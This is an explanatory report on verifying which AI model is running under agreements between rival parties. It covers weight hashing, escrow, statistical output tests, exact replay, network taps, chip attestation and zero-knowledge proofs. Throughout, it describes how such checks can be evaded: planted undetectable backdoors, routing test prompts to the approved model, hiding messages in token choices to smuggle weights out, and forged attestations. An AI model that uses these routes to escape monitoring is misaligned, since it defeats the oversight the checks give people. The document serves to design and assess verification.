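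Hashing the copy of the weights in memory prevents someone from hashing one file on the disk and then loading different weights. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU where the model will run, but the tamper-proof version of their design depends on hardware features they list as future features. Until these are available, the registration session relies on physical inspection of the computer.

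A developer could bring a specially well-behaved model to the session, but would then have to deploy that model, because no other would match the register. The fraud would therefore gain the developer nothing unless the model's good behaviour is fake.

### Flaws already in the file

Registration preserves any flaws a model has. If a developer trained in a back door, a harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, the root covers the back door too, and behavioural tests may not find it. If someone invents a better test two years later, the developer may have deleted the weights or claim to have lost them, and nobody can rebuild the 140 GB file from its 32-byte root.

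Escrow deals with this by placing a full copy where neither party can open or alter it alone, for instance in a vault with two locks, or encrypted with the key divided between them. The parties should make the copy during the test session, so they know it matches the root. When a new test appears, they open the copy together, hash it and run the test. However, escrow creates one more copy of a valuable file for somebody to steal.

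Later disclosure does not require a second copy. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes an arms-control scheme for states that will not hand over a full list of their weapons sites at the start of a negotiation. The state commits to a complete declaration at the outset and reveals it piece by piece as inspections and diplomacy advance. The paper applies the scheme to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea and presents it as suitable for any agreement that requires sharing sensitive information. An AI developer could likewise register everything on the first day, disclose the settings and system prompts after a few months, and publish the weights once openly available models are more capable than its own. Outsiders could then check the root and repeat the original tests.

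Disclosure several years later is a weak deterrent if the cheating party has already benefited. Some weights may also never be safe to publish. A party that has cheated can refuse to open its commitment, so the agreement would need to treat refusal as a breach.

### Who signs models today

Signing has become fairly common for downloadable models. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The format uses a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the model. Engineers from Google, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and several other companies contributed to it.

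According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of them is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, close in size to the example model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated OMS, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking the company's Granite models. The software is still young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, is labelled "Alpha".

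Signatures also protect only those who check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes an automatic check each time a server loads a model. Its design includes a mode that issues a warning and starts the model anyway, which the paper describes as giving no guarantee of integrity. For converted models, an Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes a signed statement at each stage, from training data to final output, that refers to the previous stage. The draft is one person's proposal and is not a standard.

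These tools mainly protect an honest developer and its customers from someone who tampers with the file before it reaches the customers. Under an agreement between rivals, the developer is the party that might cheat, and its signature proves only that it made a claim, not that the claim is true.

Aguirre and Millet present a proof of concept, a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, that partly checks the developer itself. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record hashes of the software as the machine starts. The chip then certifies which code and training data went into a fine-tuning run and which weights came out. Aguirre and Millet report that, as of July 2024, the system worked only for fine-tuning, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with public data. They add that nobody outside had audited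 it and that it could not detect poisoned data or models.

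## Checking the running model from its outputs

A verifier who holds the registered root knows exactly which model the parties approved, but not whether that model is answering users today. The running model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect. If the verifier has only these answers, it can compare them statistically with the approved model's answers. If the prover also records each request and how its computers handled it, the verifier can make a much stronger check by repeating the calculation and seeing whether it gives the recorded answer.

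### Comparing two sources of text

Chatbots choose each token partly at random, so two identical copies of a model often answer the same question differently. A single odd answer therefore doesn't show that the model was modified, and the verifier has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two collections of text could have come from the same source.

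Their test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts, each of which asks the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia.
2. The tester collects 250 continuations from the approved model, about ten per prompt, and another 250 from the service under test. Each is at most 50 tokens long.
3. For every two continuations of the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
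4. The program averages these counts within each collection and between the two, and calculates

*D* = *S*(approved, approved) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(approved, service)

where *S* is the average similarity. If the service runs the approved model, continuations from different collections are about as similar as continuations from the same one, and *D* is close to zero. To find out how large *D* gets by luck, the tester draws both collections from the approved model and repeats this 1,000 times. A service fails if its *D* exceeds 95% of these values, so an honest service fails 5% of the time.

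With samples of this size, the test's median detection rate across several kinds of change was 77.4%. The changes included converting the weights to 4-bit or 8-bit numbers and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect the smallest change, rounding full-precision weights to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an openly released model, on 1,000 examples with a low learning rate. After a single pass through the examples, or 42 small updates, the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because the training affected the model's behaviour well outside its subject. Enforcing the compute limits discussed earlier would not reveal a run this small. But a developer who wanted to hide the training could probably make it harder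 to detect, for instance by also training the model to keep its everyday answers the same.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether the answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models matched those of the original models. Testing each service cost less than a dollar. Eleven failed, though chance alone would explain only one or two failures. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than a different model's would have.

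A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for an agreement between rivals, because a verifier that tested one honest service every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year. It could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real changes unless it also collected more answers.

Later tests have not removed these limits. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from a local copy of the approved model. The test ranks the service's answer among the local ones by its probability under the approved model. If the service is running that model, every rank should be equally common across prompts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test cannot reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

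*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on maths and science questions, and a separate identification method gave broadly consistent results. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

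A provider that is cheating on purpose could try to recognise test questions and send only those to the approved model, so the verifier should make its questions look like ordinary traffic. If the model is secret, the verifier also has no copy to compare with. The parties could record the model's answers during the registration session for later comparison, but the provider might then learn the questions.

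### Changes that no questioning can find

Asking the model more questions may still miss a change. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted changes cannot be detected by any practical amount of questioning.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company plants a back door. Anyone with a secret key can alter an application slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, and the model will approve it. Other applications get the same decision that a model without the back door would have given.

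The back door relies on digital signatures, like the one a developer uses to sign its register entry. The company adds a component that checks whether an application has a valid signature hidden in its small details. If it does, the model gives the decision that the key holder wants. Otherwise the original model decides as usual. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Even after seeing some doctored applications, the bank could not produce a new one.

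The theorem is about classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. But the method doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so a similar back door in a language model seems possible.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple types of network, in which a dishonest trainer can plant a back door that no efficient method will find, even with access to all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a hidden cluster in a large random network. The networks it covers are far simpler than a modern language model, so such back doors might be possible in chatbots, but this proof doesn't show that they are.

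If the developer plants the back door after registration, it changes the weights or the code, so a hash can reveal it even though questioning the model cannot. If the back door is then used, the log of that request will contain a doctored input and an answer that the registered model would not have given, so a verifier who repeats the calculation will find a mismatch. Neither check can detect a back door that was already in the file at registration.

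### Why the same model can give different numbers

To repeat a calculation, the verifier needs the recorded prompt and answer, the settings, and a trusted computer loaded with the registered weights. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it because the verifier can feed the prompt and answer through the model together instead of generating one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues note that computers often process text three to five times faster this way.

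The result often differs slightly from the record, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

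AI chips keep more digits than this, but they also add far more numbers. In the example model, a single output of a layer can be the sum of 8,192 products. A GPU splits this sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software version, the number of chips sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the computer processes together. The batch size can change from moment to moment as users come and go.

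*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in software that converts text into lists of numbers for searching. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. Repeating the same run gave identical results.

Such small differences usually do not matter. But when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that different choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. A verifier who required identical text would accuse many honest provers.

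### Scoring an answer despite the rounding

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far a recorded answer is from the one the claimed model should have given. It relies on how most software picks tokens. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them.

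For each token in the recorded answer, the verifier calculates

gap = (*s*_v + *T* × *g*_v) − (*s*_r + *T* × *g*_r)

where *s* is a token's score from the model, *g* is its random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. The subscript *v* marks the token that wins in the verifier's calculation, and *r* marks the recorded token. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's winner is "river" with a total of 12.40. If the record has "stream", with a total of 12.38, the gap is only 0.02 and rounding could explain it. If the record has "password", with a total of 5.10, the gap is 7.30 and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

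The verifier caps the largest gaps so that a single outlier token does not dominate, then averages all the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens. It compares this average with the averages from honest runs on various chips.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts and collected answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, and different ways of dividing the work among chips. In the other runs, they changed one thing at a time, such as the number format or the temperature. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in the honest runs.

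Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three to check. The table shows the chance that a batch of its tokens from an altered run scores worse than a batch from an unaltered run. A value of 0.5 means the check does no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Conversation memory rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
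| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because A100 and H200 chips gave noticeably different results for this model, so the verifier had to accept a wider range of results as honest. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A verifier who wants to detect subtle changes should therefore match the prover's equipment where possible.

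None of the altered runs used a fine-tuned model. Broad retraining should be at least as easy to detect as rounding to 4 bits, since it changes what the model tends to write, but narrow retraining may be harder to catch. When the set-up was altered slightly, over 95% of tokens often still matched those from the correct set-up, and a model retrained on one obscure subject might match on almost everything else. Averaging over thousands of tokens would then hide the few that differed.

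One of the experiments suggests a partial remedy. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, for one token in a hundred, picked at random between the model's top two candidates. The ordinary average did not detect the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score based only on the rare large gaps perfectly separated faulty from correct outputs with 10,000 tokens. These scores take very little computation, so a verifier can use several at once.

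A prover can also log some of the model's internal numbers, compressed into a short list for each token. Comparing these lists revealed that a model was using 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But this check does not show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest prover could write any answer it liked, run it through the approved model afterwards, and log genuine numbers, so the two methods work best together.

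In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used DiFR to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They used 2,000 prompts and set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, so they didn't need a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services' answers differed more. Two of these services, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. Without a manifest that specifies the template, a verifier could easily mistake the effect of an older template for a change to the weights.

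Tests at temperature zero are also easy to cheat, because a provider can recognise such requests and use the right model only for those. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed and the exact procedure for picking tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. In this method, a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They think DiFR could handle it if the prover also logged how the software chose each token.

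### Demanding an exact match

Any tolerance for rounding gives a dishonest prover some room. It could hide messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens, for example, and use them to smuggle weights out of a data centre. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that for most software no tolerance is necessary. The rounding looks random only because nobody has recorded what determined it. Someone else can reproduce every bit of the calculation if the prover records:

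- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the chips divided the work
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it adds one whole number to the log at each step.

To test the claim, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven types of Nvidia chip. Each chip gave the same numbers all ten times. The H100's numbers also matched those of the newer H200, because their arithmetic units share a design, while the A100's were slightly different. Larger models such as GLM-4.6 also gave identical results when he repeated runs with inputs of about 120,000 tokens.

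The exception was some software for handling weights stored as small integers. It lets different parts of the chip add their results to a total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like heat and memory delays, and nobody can reproduce it afterwards. The problem affected Kimi-K2-Thinking and, with one software option, a version of Qwen3-8B. An agreement that required exact replay would have to ban such software, which Cankaya says is now rare.

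The verifier does not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of the A100, L40, L40S and H100, and tested it on Qwen3-4B. In one test with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate numbers in a part of the model matched the GPU's. On the A100, a pass through all 36 layers also matched, though with inputs of at most 250 tokens. The main failure was on the H100 with 100-token inputs, where 38% of the numbers from one step differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not imitate.

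The program has not yet imitated a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Most leading models work this way. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no type of arithmetic that his program lacks, so extending the program to these models may mainly take more work. He tested only Nvidia chips and did not cover training, where software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

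Exact replay can reveal what a looser comparison misses. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, using the wrong 4-bit format produced a discrepancy more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips, but a false batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference. With exact replay, the batch size usually affects the numbers, so a prover who secretly adds a fifth request to a declared batch of four risks being caught.

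The risk is not certain, though, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical numbers. Batch size also had no effect on the numbers from the initial processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the first request's numbers. The verifier should therefore ask for every request in a batch and check that there are as many as the prover claimed.

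In principle, exact replay detects fine-tuning or any other change to the weights that affects the calculation of a recorded answer, even if the text stays the same, because the numbers in a model's last layer depend on all the earlier calculations. The prover does not have to store all these numbers. Cankaya suggests storing a hash of the last layer's numbers at the last token, which the verifier can recompute.

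Replaying recorded answers will still miss changes that did not affect them. Liu and Tsai's edit, described earlier, altered only the numbers that represent one token, so a request without that token could replay perfectly. A match shows only that the registered model could have produced that answer, so the verifier needs many matches before it can conclude much about the whole service.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents software meant to avoid the rounding problem by calculating with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. The software gave identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs. The paper compares its speed only with a slower version of the same software, so it is unclear how much it would slow a busy commercial service.

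Another option is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's software for this reduced output by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. A fixed order makes exact replay simpler, but the verifier can no longer infer the batch size from the rounding and so loses a way to notice secret requests.

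### Replaying records in a sealed room

Even exact replay is only as good as the records. A prover that writes its own log can leave out whatever it likes, and it will not want to hand its customers' conversations to a rival. Cankaya's working draft on verification between states proposes a system that deals with both problems:

1. A network tap sits on each link between a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, and the outside world. It copies everything that passes and hashes it in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It has fixed circuits and no software to reprogram.
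2. The hashes go to the verifier by optical fibre. A splitter sends the same signal to the prover, which recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the traffic, together with a list of which hashes belong to which request and the details needed for replay.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to the data centre over a one-way link.
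5. The prover delivers the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three computers there receive the same data. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the claimed calculation again, and checks that the model is on the approved list.
7. If the computers agree, their verdict leaves the room on a link that both sides can watch. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes that the verifier picked.

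The verifier thus learns that the chosen records are in order, without reading them. The prover keeps its data inside its own building.

The only parts of the design that both sides have to inspect are enclosures and optical components. A basic splitter, for instance, is just two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The design does not need a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya thinks is close to impossible for rival states to build. He points out that three decades of nuclear arms control research produced only extremely simple ones.

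Within the sealed room, each side may still need fast AI chips that it does not fully trust. It also has a trusted device, which can be very simple. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so a rigged chip can't simply copy that result. The device then compares the chips' result with the claimed one.

If the traffic is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the check. If the replay gives a different result, or the computers disagree, an investigation follows. Disagreements can leak information, because the verifier's computer could send out one bit by giving a deliberately wrong verdict. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to allow.

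No one has yet built the complete system. It is unclear how much of the traffic leaving a group of servers a replay could explain, because a lot of it has nothing to do with answering users. The prover might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a leak of one kilobit a second could carry about 60 tokens a second. That might be enough to serve a few users secretly, but not a large number.

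The hardware firm Amodo is working on some of the components. Cankaya reports that it has compared different kinds of tap for signal loss, reliability and delay, and has run early-stage experiments on wiping servers' memory. It is also investigating whether simple optical splitters work at the speeds of the links between AI servers. If they do, taps could monitor that traffic too, quickly and at a realistic cost. If not, the taps may have to stay on the links to the outside. Cankaya reports no trial of the taps, the records and the sealed room together.

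### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random picks are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and a larger share would be more likely to be caught. So if all 300 checks are clean, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records are false. For *n* clean checks, the 95% upper limit on the share of false records is roughly 3/*n*.

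| Clean checks | Upper limit on false records (95% confidence) | Chance of catching cheating in 0.1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so checking a large service to the same percentage takes no more work than checking a small one. Cankaya cites an average of about 6,000 tokens per request, counting both prompt and answer. For the example model, replaying 300 such requests requires 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 6,000 × 300, or 2.5 × 10^17 operations, which takes one H100 about ten minutes. Imitating the rounding on ordinary processors would take at least ten times as much computing.

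However, a small percentage of false records can hide a lot of cheating in a large service. If a company answers a billion requests a day, 1% is ten million. The fine-tuning run from earlier, on 10 million tokens, needs only as much computing as 5,000 average requests. If the prover hid it by filing 5,000 false records, these would be 0.0005% of the day's total, and 300 checks would have a 0.15% chance of catching one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 600,000 checks.

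Fifteen H100s could replay that many requests in a day, so the computing is affordable. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of honest records would produce 6,000 false alarms a day, too many to investigate. This makes exact replay worth the trouble, because an honest, correctly logged record should fail only if something has malfunctioned.

The formula relies on the same assumptions as the earlier example of random checks: the taps capture every record, every false record fails its check, and each record is equally likely to be selected. If one group of servers has an untapped cable, even 10,000 checks without a failure provide no evidence about the answers sent through it.

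Giving each record the same chance of being checked is difficult. The taps in Cankaya's design hash groups of packets regardless of where requests begin and end, so a randomly chosen hash is more likely to come from a long answer than a short one. A prover who cheated only in short answers would therefore face fewer checks than the formula implies. The verifier could instead choose from the prover's list of requests, but would then have to ensure that the list accounts for every hash.

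## Checking the running model with secure hardware or cryptographic proofs

Re-computation requires running the model a second time on computers that both sides have agreed to trust. The verifier can avoid this by having a chip sign a report of the code and weights it has loaded, or by having the prover attach a mathematical proof to an answer. Signed reports take little computing and work on today's chips, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. Proofs do not require that trust, but making one takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

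### How a chip reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected region of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the region's memory with a key that no software can read, so even the data centre's administrators see only scrambled data. Newer versions protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary AI software can run inside a TEE with few changes.

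Cloud customers mostly want TEEs for privacy. For an agreement, the useful feature is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the code and data it has loaded. As Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, this relies on a unique pair of keys inside the device and a certificate from the maker that vouches for them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how AI services use these parts. For the example model, an attestation could go like this:

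1. The server starts. Each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip folds that hash into a running total called the measurement: new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of next program). Later programs can add to the total but cannot undo it.
2. The protected virtual machine starts. It asks each GPU for a signed report of its own and sets up an encrypted link to it.
3. A loading program, which the chip has already measured, copies the 140 GB of weights to the GPUs, computes their Merkle root and adds it to the report.
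4. The protected machine generates a new pair of keys. It puts the public key in the report and keeps the private one to itself.
5. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that includes this number, the measurement and the version of its built-in software.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate. The random number shows that the report is fresh. The measurement and the root must match the register, and the chip's software must have no known flaw.
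7. The protected machine signs each answer with its private key, so anyone who holds the report can tell which answers came from it.

Companies already sell most of this. Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds verification tools, says in its guide *Confidential Computing & TEEs* that the things its system attests to include a hash of the model's weights and a key for checking later results. Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains that customers can download the signed report and check it with the chip's maker, so they do not have to rely on Lucid's word.

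The signature shows only that someone with a key certified by the maker signed these measurements after the verifier chose the random number. To conclude that the registered model is running, the verifier has to assume that the key never left the chip and that the chip measured correctly. The verifier also has to trust the loading program, because the chip measured that program and not the weights. If the program hashes the weights and then converts them to another number format, the report covers numbers that the GPU never uses.

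The measurement also describes the machine only as it started, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system could change the software later. Some settings may be missing from the measurement, and changing them can alter what the software does while the report stays the same. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system.

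Finally, a matching hash does not show that the software obeys the agreement. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the program the chip measured. This is hard when the code is a trade secret.

### What today's chips support and what it costs

Intel and AMD make processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips extend this protection to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that the protection reduced the throughput of H100s by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches or longer inputs.

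Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared performance with and without confidential computing on a single server with eight B200s. With well-configured software, confidential computing slowed inference by about 1–3%. A model with 229 billion weights, spread over four of the chips, slowed by about 1.5%. With standard software, the slowdown could be 30–40%. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10–13%.

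The slowdown came from communication, because the chips calculate as fast as before but have to encrypt what they send. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands per step, this made a step 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the commands, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and bundling commands does not help with that.

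An overhead of a few per cent is modest for verifying an agreement, but Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead and assumed that the system was secure.

### When the cheat owns the machine

TEEs are designed mainly to stop hostile software, such as a program run by a dishonest administrator. But under an agreement, the prover owns the building, so it can open the server in private.

In one kind of physical attack, the attacker places a device on the wires between the processor and its memory and uses the traffic to extract secret keys. Another physical attack exploits predictable encryption, in which repeated data produces recognisable patterns. Gloria Z considers key extraction by such methods relatively easy for a state. Other attacks need only software, and infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Chip makers can patch many of these, so a verifier should reject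 reports from unpatched chips. Cameras, locked cages and guards defend against physical attacks, and under an agreement both the verifier and the prover must be able to oversee them.

Anyone with a stolen signing key can sign a report of any measurement without using the chip. The prover could then run an altered model while sending the verifier reports that pass its checks. The chip maker could forge the same reports without stealing a key, since it issues the certificates.

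### Whether rival states can rely on the same chip

The main certificates come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. China could rely on them only if it believed that the US government had not obtained the keys or ordered a back door. The United States would have less reason to worry about the makers, but if the servers were in China, Chinese engineers could take their time attacking them.

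Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely give up on making processors that two rival states can both trust. He doubts that commercial firms can defend their products against foreign governments, let alone their own. Inspecting the finished chip does little to rule out tampering either. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. For these reasons, his own design needs no shared chips.

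Supporters of attestation reply that it already exists and that commercial customers are paying to improve it. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on protected hardware. An auditor could ask these services for the same report that a customer's phone checks automatically. If the protection fails, the companies lose customers, so they have their own reason to repair it. She accepts that relying on the keys means trusting the chip maker, unless each chip derives its identity from its own physical irregularities.

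Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The trial is meant to check where the computers are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. Attestation provides the evidence about the model. A separate control board starts before the main computer, checks that computer's built-in software and signs readings of its power use. Other devices monitor and restrict the network, and another machine compares all this evidence with a signed description of the job. The design avoids depending on any single component, since a forged report from the GPU would also have to agree with the power and network readings.

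The institute's red team, whose job is to break the system, writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. The plan covers forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network traffic and physical tampering, among other things. Lucid's goals for the system include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting when somebody moves a GPU. Lucid promises to publish failures as well as successes.

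By summer 2026, Amodo said the testbed was operating, but neither company's account includes results, so there is no evidence yet that the combined defences withstand a skilled attacker. Even if they do, the testbed's sixteen GPUs are a tiny fraction of those in a large data centre, and Lucid calls the set-up "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

Attestation is probably good enough for a regulator checking a domestic company, as long as somebody also guards the servers. Between rival states, it could be a useful extra check because a forger would have to fake the attestation too, but Cankaya's objections are strong enough that nobody should rely on it alone.

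### Purpose-built verification hardware

If existing chips can't be trusted, designers could make new ones with verification built in. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the US think tank IFP, argues for this approach because current technology lacks trustworthy ways to check AI systems without intrusive oversight.

Gloria Z considers it possible in theory to fix the approved weights permanently in a chip's circuits. This would make fine-tuning on that chip impossible, but the chip could never run another model, and even a lawful repair to the model would require a new chip. Developers replace their models so often that few would want such a chip.

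A more flexible proposal would add a small security processor to each AI chip and enclose both in a case that reveals tampering. This processor would enforce the agreed rules while the AI chip did the heavy calculation. Because it is small and separate, both sides could examine its design in detail. Open designs for security chips already exist, and some Chromebooks use one of them, OpenTitan. But an open design does not prove that the factory made the chip correctly, so Cankaya's objection about hidden sabotage still applies.

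Other designs control the cables and leave the AI chips unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which builds on network taps, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to remove hidden messages that hashing the traffic cannot stop, such as signals in the timing of packets. Like Cankaya's design, it does not need a processor that both sides trust. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together. In a typical procedure for this, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the random value, so neither side can steer the result.

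Cankaya wants a system that the parties can install within weeks or months, but new AI chips take years to arrive. Devices on the cables could be ready sooner and would work with the chips that data centres already have.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would make much of this dispute irrelevant. The prover first publishes a commitment to the weights. For a given prompt and answer, it then produces a file showing that the committed model gives that answer. The verifier checks the file on an ordinary computer and learns nothing about the weights. The check works even if the prover's chip has been sabotaged, because a wrong calculation would not pass.

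Checking such a proof takes far less work than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, sumcheck. A model mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the products, and sumcheck lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up the terms.

Suppose that the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and falsely claims that they add up to 11. The true sum is 10. The verifier treats the numbers as values of a function *g*(*x*, *y*) at the four corners of a square, so that *g*(0,0) = 3, *g*(0,1) = 1, *g*(1,0) = 4 and *g*(1,1) = 2. The simplest formula that fits is

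*g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y*

The check goes as follows:

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is 4 + 2*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To support its claim of 11, the prover has to send something else, such as 4 + 3*x*.
2. The verifier picks a random value, say *x* = 5. The false formula gives 19 and the true one gives 14. The prover must now defend the claim that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 19.
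3. The verifier asks for *g*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The truth is 8 − 2*y*, but the prover needs values that add up to 19, so it sends 8 + 3*y*.
4. The verifier picks *y* = 7. The prover's formula gives 29. The prover must then use its commitment to show the true value of *g*(5,7), which is −6, and the lie is exposed.

A false line and a true line cross at no more than one point, so a cheating prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick that point. Real systems choose from so many values that this practically never happens. Each round also halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 products, like those in the example model, takes 13 rounds (2^13 = 8,192). In practice a hash function supplies the random values, so the prover can produce the whole proof without waiting for the verifier.

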